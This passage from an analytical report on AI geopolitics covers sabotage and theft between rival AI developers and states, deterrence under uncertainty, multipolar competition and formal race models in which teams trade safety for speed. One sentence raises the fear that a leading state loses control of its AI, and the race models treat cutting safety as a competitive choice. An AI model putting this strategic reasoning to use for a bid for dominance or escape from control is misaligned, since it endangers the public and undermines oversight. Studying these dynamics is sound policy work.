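Sabotage would also set back a follower that learns from the leader. Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, so delaying the next American model would delay what they could learn from it. Waiting also saves money, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls over time. Stealing a model's weights could close the gap more directly than sabotage while leaving the leader's project running. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay defending MAIM suggests that such a theft would itself count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the capability gap between the two states.

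According to the same comment, states do have less reason to attack if both are confident that the gap will stay small, but if progress accelerated, a short lag could become a large difference in capability. In the formula, faster progress would raise *v*. If *v* were 30 a month instead of 10, the rival that is four months behind would gain 60 from an attack and have reason to strike. The formula leaves out the fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, a danger that a rival could not escape by catching up.

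American measures against distillation, theft and chip exports are meant to keep Chinese developers further behind. If they work, the United States has longer to use its lead, and China has more to gain from sabotage.

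## Whether mutual uncertainty restrains or provokes attack

A government deciding whether to attack or coerce a rival has to guess how the rival would respond, whether its own systems would work, how strong the rival is, and whether the balance of power is about to shift. Some writers on AI expect this uncertainty to restrain states, while others expect it to cause wars. Both could be right, because doubt about retaliation may discourage an attack even when doubt about next year's balance of power encourages one. This section covers decisions by states, not companies.

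### How the rival would respond

Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that an attacker need only believe there is a good chance of it (*Implications for Military Policy*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in "The Bishops and the Bomb" (The New York Review of Books, June 1983) that the unpredictability of nuclear war deters leaders whatever their governments' doctrines say. He called this effect existential deterrence. It requires each side to be able to retaliate with many thermonuclear weapons after being attacked. If Bundy was right, a state that meets this condition gains little from having more weapons than its rival or a cleverer plan for using them.

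Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, find support for a similar view in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet by their account Kennedy came to see superiority as "a fool's gambit". The outcome can be read either way, because the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba but Kennedy privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

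A government can also use uncertainty to coerce, as Schelling (1980) explained in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960). A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, but a government can mobilise its forces or start a small clash, creating a risk of a larger war that neither side wants or fully controls. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where anyone might slip, rather than a cliff that someone would have to jump off.

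Suppose a war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side, and winning the dispute is worth 50 units to one state and 20 to the other. The first state can accept a risk of war of up to 5 per cent, and the second only 2 per cent. The first should therefore be able to make the second back down by raising the risk to 3 per cent. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares such contests to auctions in which states bid with risk. However, the risk has to be real, so if neither state backed down, three such crises in 100 would end in a war that neither wanted.

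Uncertainty is more dangerous when a government fears that its rival will strike first. Schelling (1958) asks in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational players could each become more likely to attack because of what they think the other fears. For example, suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 20 if it strikes first and 60 if it is struck first. Striking first then makes sense if the chance of being attacked is above one in three. The state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has already decided to attack, which isn't enough to justify striking. But it also thinks that, if the rival hasn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival wrongly expects an attack and will strike to forestall it. The total chance of being attacked is then 36 per cent, so the state strikes, even though it would have preferred peace.

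Second-strike forces make this much less likely. If the state would lose 50 by striking first, because the rival could still retaliate, striking would make sense only if the chance of being attacked exceeded 83 per cent. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that matching an enemy's weapons does not guarantee such forces, because one outdated bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground.

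Fearon thinks AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war through such fears during a crisis than to tempt a leader into a planned disarming strike. Even a modest improvement in one side's ability to find the other's weapons could make both more nervous.

### Whether one's own systems would work

Military operations depend on computers, and AI is likely to make it easier to break into them. Fearon points out that a state may not know whether a rival has compromised its systems in a way that matters, and when something fails, it may be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. If both sides have this problem to about the same degree, neither can fully trust a complex operation to work, which makes starting one riskier. Fearon thinks this could be a mild force for peace.

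Consider an attack that would be worth 100 if it succeeded and would cost 60 if it failed, including any retaliation. It has a 50 per cent chance of success if the attacker's systems are clean, which gives an expected gain of

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the rival has penetrated those systems, in which case the attack would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. The overall chance of success falls to 30 per cent, and the expected result is

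0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12.

A government that would have attacked if it trusted its systems now does better by doing nothing.

Here the doubt can only reduce the chance of success. If the government instead thought a 10 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance equally likely, the average would still be 50 per cent, and a government that cared only about the average would attack. Doubt that leaves the average unchanged restrains only governments that are cautious about bad outcomes.

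Better AI would not necessarily remove these doubts. Fearon thinks it would be hard to tell whether an AI system's forecast of the result of an attack on a nuclear power was better than a human one or badly misleading, because nobody could rehearse such an attack. He also notes that if a general chose between plans by privately tossing a coin, even a superintelligent opponent could not predict the choice before the order went out. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders might still rely too heavily on AI forecasts in a crisis.

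A defender that doubts its own systems can also become more dangerous. A government that isn't sure its missiles would survive an attack, or that its orders would get through, has a reason to fire early or automate its response. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Fearon's argument also depends on both sides being vulnerable. A state that could find every intrusion into its own systems would no longer share its rival's doubts. He thinks the overall effect is unclear if AI gives both sides much better cyber defences as well as better attacks.

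### What the rival can do

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why states fight. War is costly, so there should normally be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One of his explanations is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it.

If two states dispute something worth 100 and war would cost each of them 10, they can reach a deal when they agree about who would probably win. Suppose instead that state A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but state B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent. A expects war to be worth 70 − 10, so it won't accept less than 60. B expects to lose 40 + 10, so it won't concede more than 50. In general, no deal is possible when

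(*a* − *b*) × *V* > *c* + *d*,

where *a* is A's estimate of its own chance, *b* is B's estimate of A's chance, *V* is the value of what they are fighting over, and *c* and *d* are the costs of war to A and B.

Rendall and colleagues apply this idea to AI and warn that two states could go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. AI capability is hard to measure, and each government may read the evidence in its own favour. In a crisis, leaders may also have to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data in very little time.

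The same errors could make both sides too pessimistic, which would leave more room for a deal. Even when both are too optimistic, the losses they expect from fighting limit the risk of war. If those losses in the example were 40 for each state instead of 10, A would accept 30 and B would concede 80, so they could still settle. Overconfidence is therefore more likely to cause attacks that carry small losses for the attacker, including many cyberattacks, than a deliberate nuclear war.

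### Concealing or revealing a capability

States can't easily correct each other's estimates by talking, because a weak state can get a better deal by pretending to be strong. A strong state may have reason to hide its strength if proving it would destroy the advantage. "Conceal or Reveal?" (Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, 2020) examines this problem for secret military capabilities. A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but once the rival knows, it can develop a countermeasure.

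The dilemma is especially severe for cyberattacks. If the United States revealed that it had a way into a particular Chinese data centre, engineers there could find the weakness and fix it, whereas a missile in a hardened silo is still useful after an enemy has photographed it. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. It could not have deterred the United States while it was secret, and its discovery gave American defenders a chance to remove it.

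A state can sometimes show what it can do without showing how. For example, foreign governments could learn from CAISI's Chrome score for Claude Mythos Preview that an American company had a powerful tool for cyberattacks, but not which weaknesses it might exploit. They could still improve their defences generally. Green and Long find that a state can more easily decide to reveal a capability when a rival would struggle to counter it, or when the state has others that could replace it.

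Secrecy also makes mutual overconfidence more likely. Each state knows its own hidden capabilities but can only guess at the other's. Both may think, with some justification, that the other underestimates them, and neither can correct the mistake without revealing some of what it has hidden.

### Whether the balance is about to shift

Fearon's 1995 article also explains how a commitment problem could lead two states to war even if they agreed completely about each other's strength. Suppose both expect one to become much stronger. The rising state could promise not to use its new power to demand more, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

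It can reverse the decision in the earlier example, where the attack had a 30 per cent chance of success and an expected result of −12. Let *s* be the chance that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage within a year, which would cost the attacker 200. The attacker also expects to lose its access to the rival's systems before it learns whether this will happen. A successful attack would prevent the rival from gaining the advantage, but a failed one would not. Waiting is then worth −200*s*, and attacking now is worth

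0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × (60 + 200*s*).

| Chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 |
| 10 per cent | −20 | −26 |
| 20 per cent | −40 | −40 |
| 30 per cent | −60 | −54 |

Once the chance exceeds 20 per cent, attacking becomes the better choice, even though the attack's probability of success is unchanged at 30 per cent.

This result holds only if waiting means losing the opportunity to attack. Suppose the chance of a shift is 30 per cent, but the government could wait until it knew whether the shift was coming and then attack with the same chance of success. Waiting would be worth about −46, compared with −54 for attacking immediately, so the government would wait. Fear of losing access can therefore cause an attack that fear of a rival's progress alone would not.

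Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one now. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Because this restraint comes from disbelief, clear signs that a rival's AI was improving explosively would raise *s*, and they think leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis.

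### Whether greater clarity would help

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will be unsure about each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. Kreps compares the present to 1945–62, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

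She concludes that developing AGI faster could make the world safer if states could watch each other's progress. She imagines governments using AGI to predict the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and how a rival would interpret them. Rivals might misread each other less if their systems made similar forecasts. She assumes that governments could see test results and the scale of training runs, but not every technical detail.

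Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Kreps acknowledges that a state that disclosed its progress could fall behind one that didn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She also accepts that shared systems could spread the same mistaken assumptions to everyone. The early Cold War is also an imperfect test. Both countries' nuclear forces became harder to destroy after 1962, so clearer information may not be the main reason relations became more stable.

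More information would reduce overconfidence but might make the commitment problem worse. In the example above, a government would have a reason to attack if it learned that its rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage was 30 per cent rather than 10. Faster progress could also leave less time for negotiation.

Drexler, by contrast, thinks uncertainty gives states a reason to cooperate. They don't know what the next generation of AI will do, what their rivals have developed or stolen, or whether their own intelligence agencies are right. No state can therefore be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, and Drexler thinks all of them should look for less risky ways to become secure. He suggests starting with joint work on safety standards, defensive technology and ways to check each other's weapons without seeing sensitive details. States could keep competing while they did this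 and cooperate more closely later.

Uncertainty about who will win doesn't by itself make cooperation the better choice. A state with an even chance of winning might race harder if it thought losing would mean domination by its rival. Drexler's early steps avoid much of this problem because they don't require either side to give up its current position. For the same reason, they may do little to slow the competition.

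Drexler also recognises that the end of uncertainty could be dangerous, because a state that became convinced it was losing, rightly or wrongly, might take extreme measures. In one scenario he describes, the state explodes a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including those in data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly injuring anyone. The attacker would be gambling that its rival would respond in kind rather than by bombing cities.

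### When doubt restrains

Doubt is most likely to prevent an attack when it concerns the attack itself and its consequences. An attack on dozens of well-defended data centres could fail in many ways, and the attacker could not rule out terrible retaliation from surviving forces. A government considering an attack must also be able to tolerate waiting, either because the balance is changing slowly or because it expects another chance to act. Its leaders have to recognise how little they know, since misplaced confidence in a forecast would remove their restraint even though the attack would still be risky.

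The United States and China now meet most of these conditions when it comes to a large, open attack on each other's AI industries. Doubt restrains covert sabotage much less, since sabotage can be cheap and anonymous. The attacker may also have reason to use its access before someone discovers it, and faster AI progress would leave the attacker less time to find out whether an attack was necessary.

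## What changes with more than two rivals

Strategists developed most of deterrence theory for two sides. AI development involves two leading states, several near-peer companies and some smaller states that supply chips, machinery or money. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether having more rivals makes conflict more or less likely.

### The dispute over two powers and many

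Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that a system of several great powers is more stable than a system of two. By stability they meant that no state comes to dominate, most states survive and no large war breaks out. Two powers form a single pair, while five form ten. States that oppose each other on one issue may also need each other on another. A government with more rivals has less attention for each. If an escalating quarrel takes up at least 30 per cent of a government's attention, a government that divides its attention evenly could have such a quarrel with each of three rivals, but not with each of four. They still expected systems of several powers to break down in the long run.

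Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year. According to Wayman's *Bipolarity and War*, Waltz thought the two Cold War superpowers deterred each other with second-strike forces and were strong enough to restrain their own allies. Waltz also thought that divided attention leads to miscalculation.

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) compares two crises to show how dependence on allies limits a state's choices. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. In 1956 the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, and could do so safely because its own security depended little on either ally.

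Wayman found some support for both sides in data on wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965. He separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. In the twentieth century, wars were more likely when states had split into two hostile camps, but the nineteenth-century data did not fit that pattern. These are correlations, and nuclear weapons may explain the absence of a great-power war after 1945 at least as well as the number of powers does.

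Among states, AI is closer to Waltz's two-power world, since the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else and each knows whom to watch. The companies look more like Deutsch and Singer's several powers, but the argument about attention doesn't suit them, because a company has to beat only the best alternative to its model, whoever makes it. Extra rivals add to the pressure on a company by shortening the time between competing releases. If every developer releases a new flagship every four months, at evenly spaced times, a company with one rival faces a new competing model every four months, while a company with four rivals faces one every month.

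Although OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, both want to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. This shared interest gives them a reason to cooperate, but it also groups companies by country, which is closer to the two hostile camps in Wayman's data.

Waltz's (2000) concern about miscalculation applies better to AI developers. He notes that uncertainty about states' relative capabilities multiplies as their number grows. Two developers can be ranked by capability in only two ways, but five can be ranked in 120, and unreleased models make it hard to know which ranking is correct.

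### Sabotage when others are close behind

Suppose developer A is at the frontier, B is two months behind and C is four months behind, and all three improve at the same speed. A saboteur then sets A back by six months. B is now in first place, and the frontier is only two months behind where it would have been. In general, if the attack sets the leader back *d* months and the nearest untouched developer is *L* months behind, the frontier moves back by

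min(*d*, *L*).

To delay the frontier by six months, the saboteur would have to set A back by six months, B by four and C by two. If each operation had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed only about a third of the time.

The value of the attack depends on which government ordered it. B's government would have gained first place for its developer. C's government would have moved B into first place, although C would now be two months behind the leader instead of four. A government that feared superintelligence would have gained only two months of delay. Near-peer developers therefore make MAIM's threat to stop a bid for dominance less convincing, but the runner-up still has a motive to attack.

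The example assumes that the followers don't depend on the leader. If B had been distilling A's models, the frontier would fall back by more than two months. But A's customers and engineers might move to B and speed up its work. An attack on a supplier that all three shared could delay everyone, possibly including the attacker's own developers.

### A duel among three

Three players take turns shooting until only one is alive. The weakest hits one time in three, the middle player two times in three, and the strongest every time. They fire in that order, and each knows the others' hit rates.

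The weakest does best by deliberately missing. The middle player then shoots at the strongest, who would otherwise kill him on the next turn. If that shot hits, the weakest has the first shot in a duel with the middle player and wins with probability 3/7. If it misses, the strongest kills the middle player, and the weakest gets one shot with a 1/3 chance of hitting. His overall chance of survival is

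2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63,

or about 40 per cent. If he fires at the strongest instead and hits, the middle player has the first shot at him, and his chance falls to 1/7. If he misses, he is no worse off than if he had held fire. His chance is then

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189,

or about 31 per cent. When the weakest holds fire, the strongest survives only 22 per cent of the time, less often than either of the others.

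By the same logic, a third AI power might do best by leaving the two leaders to weaken each other. It would have reason not to attack but little reason to make peace between them. A leader might hide its strength to avoid becoming the obvious target.

The strongest player does badly mainly because he fires last. If the order were reversed, he would kill the middle player at once and survive with probability 2/3. An AI leader would probably not have to wait its turn. Each player also wants to be the sole survivor. If they cared only about staying alive, they could all keep missing on purpose. Developers and states, however, can usually coexist with their rivals, and sabotage rarely eliminates a rival for good. Players in the duel also lose nothing by holding fire, whereas an AI power that waits may fall further behind.

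### Leaving it to someone else

Several states may want a rival's project stopped, but each would prefer that another state take the risk. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In a simple version, each of *n* states gains 1 if the project is stopped, and any state that acts loses 0.2. One state is enough to stop the project, and all decide at the same time without consulting each other.

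Acting is then worth 0.8. If each state waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth 1 − *q*^(*n*−1), because it fails only when all the others wait too. In the equilibrium where every state behaves alike, acting and waiting are worth the same, so *q*^(*n*−1) = 0.2. The chance that nobody acts is

*q*^*n* = 0.2^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| Number of states | Chance that a given state acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
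|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |

A developer planning a bid for dominance would therefore have a somewhat better chance of escaping sabotage if more states opposed it. When a state loses half as much by acting as it gains from success, the chance that nobody acts is 25 per cent with two states and 42 per cent with five. The amount a state loses by acting affects this chance more than the number of states does.

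This game results in too many attacks more often than none. In more than half of all cases, at least two states strike without coordinating, and the victim could mistake their separate, limited operations for the start of a joint campaign.

The calculation treats the states as identical, which they are not. If one has much more at stake or much better means of sabotage, the others may expect it to act, and the number of bystanders hardly matters. For an American project, that state would probably be China. The calculation also leaves out that states can talk to each other beforehand and that an attack may fail.

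### Working out who attacked

A victim that wants to retaliate has to know whom to punish. Suppose investigators find computer code that is five times as likely to turn up if a particular state carried out the attack as if any other suspect did. If there are two equally likely suspects, the probability that this state is guilty rises to 83 per cent. If there are five, it rises to only 56 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure, a victim with two suspects would need evidence that was 19 times as likely if this state was guilty as if the other was, and a victim with five suspects would need evidence that was 76 times as likely.

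A victim that waits until it is nearly certain who attacked will often punish nobody, which makes sabotage less risky. If it instead punished the most likely of the five suspects, it would hit an innocent state 44 per cent of the time and might gain a second enemy. This would also weaken the assurance that Schelling thought deterrence needs, because a state that expects to be blamed for other states' attacks has less to gain by holding back.

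Motive can mislead investigators too. In the sabotage example, B gained first place, so A's government would probably suspect B's government first, even if C's was responsible. C's government might plant evidence to strengthen that suspicion, since a conflict between A and B could help C catch up.

### Coalitions against a leader

Waltz notes that a state with too much power may prompt others to pool their efforts against it. If the leader has 10 units of computing power and two followers have 6 and 5, the followers together have 11, slightly more than the leader. Once the leader reaches 12, the followers can't match it by allying unless they also expand. To make full use of their combined chips, they need to share their methods, and by doing so each would strengthen a possible future rival.

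Potential opponents often fail to unite in time. Waltz points out that German leaders hoped before both world wars that their opponents would not unite. With three powers, the two weaker ones can restrain the strongest, but any two can also combine against the third. According to Motin, many observers now count China, Russia and the United States as the world's three great powers, but there has been no earlier three-power system in the modern era. Russia has no developer near the frontier, yet its nuclear weapons would make it hard for either AI leader to ignore.

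Allies could also draw a leader into a war, as in 1914. The United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, argues that the United States cannot build military-grade AI in isolation. The United States may therefore find it harder to withhold support from these partners than it did from Britain and France in the 1956 Suez crisis.

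A coalition could instead unite rivals against superintelligence itself. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to former enemies forming an alliance against an urgent common threat. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would in effect turn a many-sided problem back into a two-sided one. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would have few parties so that it could respond quickly.

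MIRI argues that such a coalition could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The United States and China would first have to fear superintelligence more than they feared each other. Controlling chips would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power an outsider needs.

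### When the rivals are companies

Companies generally cannot lawfully strike back at an attacker. In the United States, even a company that has been hacked may not break into the attacker's computers. A developer can instead close a rival's accounts, refuse to sell to it, sue it or ask the government to act. These responses may be too slow to protect a lead, since leads often last only weeks and a trade-secret lawsuit can take years. An American judgment is also hard to enforce against a company whose assets are in China.

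The law can deter companies in the same country better than threats deter states. A court can identify the offender, seize its money and send its managers to prison. But it mostly can't punish lawful competition, including an early release that forces rivals to hurry.

A developer attacked from abroad depends on its government to retaliate, but their interests can differ. Suppose A and B in the sabotage example are both American and C is Chinese. The attack sets A back six months and may ruin its business, but the American lead over C shrinks by only two months. The US government might decide that this loss does not justify a confrontation with China. When a country has several near-peer developers, each has less reason to count on its government's protection.

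The government may also be in conflict with the company. JIIA reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards from its models, and that the government responded with an official ban. Claude nevertheless remained deeply embedded in targeting operations in Iran. In Waltz's theory, superpowers can discipline an ally because they don't need it. The American government had other AI suppliers, but it still could not quickly do without Anthropic.

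Coalitions also work differently among companies. Competitors that agree to delay their products could break competition law, even if their purpose is safety. But one company can buy another, which permanently combines their chips and staff and leaves one fewer rival.

### A deterrent role for middle powers

Middle powers are states such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which have considerable influence but can't match the leaders in AI. Brookings, an American research institute, cites estimates that US private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025 and that five American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could spend nearly as much. Proposals to give them a deterrent role therefore rely on trade, shared defences or, in a few cases, military threats.

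The most ambitious proposal would have middle powers sign a binding agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the agreement. They would jointly impose heavier penalties on any country that pursued dangerous research, up to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.

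The population requirement would be harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have well over 20 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other populous countries. The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time. If a ban depended on five suppliers and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of maintaining it, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 per cent. ASML's near-monopoly avoids this problem because the Dutch government could interrupt supply on its own, but Washington and Beijing would then know which government and company to pressure. A superpower that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might accept even severe economic losses to reach it.

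Another design would place most advanced chips in a few sites under an international body and let about 30 per cent of its member states switch them off. This low threshold would make it hard for a superpower to protect a dangerous project, but it would also produce more mistaken shutdowns. If each of ten members had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly voting for a shutdown, at least three would do so about 7 per cent of the time, while a majority almost never would. The two leaders would also have to hand over their chips first.

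Some advocates hope that France and Britain would push them to do so by warning that they might eventually attack data centres, a threat implicitly backed by their nuclear forces. Neither government could easily make that threat credible against the United States, an ally both rely on for defence.

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, instead expects American companies to develop superintelligence. It advises middle powers to use America's need for help against China as leverage. Following this advice would take much less effort, but their leverage would last only while the competition was close. If their help gave the United States a decisive advantage, nothing would force it to keep its promises to them. The plan would also deepen the division between the American and Chinese camps, whereas a separate coalition of middle powers might mediate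 between them.

Middle powers could do more for their own security without threatening anyone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that they are stronger working together. Sharing warnings and repairing software jointly would be deterrence by denial, which requires neither a superpower's consent nor a reliable way to identify attackers. Testing the strongest models early would still help. An executive order that President Trump signed around the start of June asks developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary, and other governments would have to negotiate their own access.

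## How close competition changes safety effort in formal models

Several researchers have built mathematical models of how competitors trade safety for speed. Some of the models cover states, and some also cover companies. They show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race, but not how states or companies behave in practice. In this section, a situation is stable if no competitor gains by cutting safety.

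### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

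A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

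*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could have expected nearly 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.3 by staying behind. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. As the lead approaches zero, the risk approaches 100 per cent, even if enmity is low.

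These percentages are not forecasts. A lead of 0.2 means the leader could take 20 percentage points more care than the runner-up and still draw level. Nobody knows how many months or benchmark points such a lead would be for real developers.

### More competitors

The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of *n* teams leads the runner-up by 1/(*n* + 1) on average. At *e* = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the expected risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

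Only the runner-up affects the leader's choice of safety effort. A new team that everyone knows is far behind would change nothing, so the risk depends on the number of near-peers rather than the total number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but a merger of two near-peers could create the dominant developer that rival states fear.

### What competitors know about each other

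Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. They compare the latter to AI researchers who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Such a team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Let capabilities range from 0 to *µ*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* then raises the chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The cut also costs the team *ε*/*n*, because its AI is less safe if it wins. The gain and the cost balance at

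*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. A large *µ* means that differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting safety.

The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas.

| Capability range (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
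| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and teams that know they are evenly matched push each other to cut safety. But when enmity is moderate, as in the last two rows, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

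In this model the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is *d* higher than the other's, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*)),

where e^ is the exponential function and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

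*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that knowledge of rivals is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. When decisiveness is lower and luck matters more, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the danger of learning that it is close. In one example from an earlier draft, the turning point is at a decisiveness of about 6.

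Luck also makes parity less dangerous. In their model, two equally capable states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of

min(1, 2 / (*m* × *e*)).

With enmity of 1, safety is 10 per cent if *m* is 20, 50 per cent if *m* is 4, and 100 per cent if *m* is 2 or less. Disaster is certain at parity in the original model because it assumes that luck plays no part.

AI developers know more about each other than the secretive states in these formal models do, but less than the fully informed states, because they can't test the AI systems that a rival keeps in-house. Inspections that revealed those systems might help early in a race but do harm later. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects proof that a rival is years from success to calm a race between states. But proof that the rival is about to succeed could make a lagging state deploy an unsafe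 system immediately.

### Whether being level is the worst position

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over many periods. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough can use the technology without any risk of disaster, but its rival may win first.

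If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard holds back and the race becomes riskier if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it expects to lose a patient race, so it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might. Their results describe the safest outcome that competing states could settle on, so real races could be more dangerous.

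Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find another way in which parity can be both dangerous and useful. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Winning by racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and winning after a pause carries none. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. The game has four regions:

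- In "Preemption", both states race.
- In "Trust", a joint pause and a joint race can both last, depending on what each state expects of the other.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

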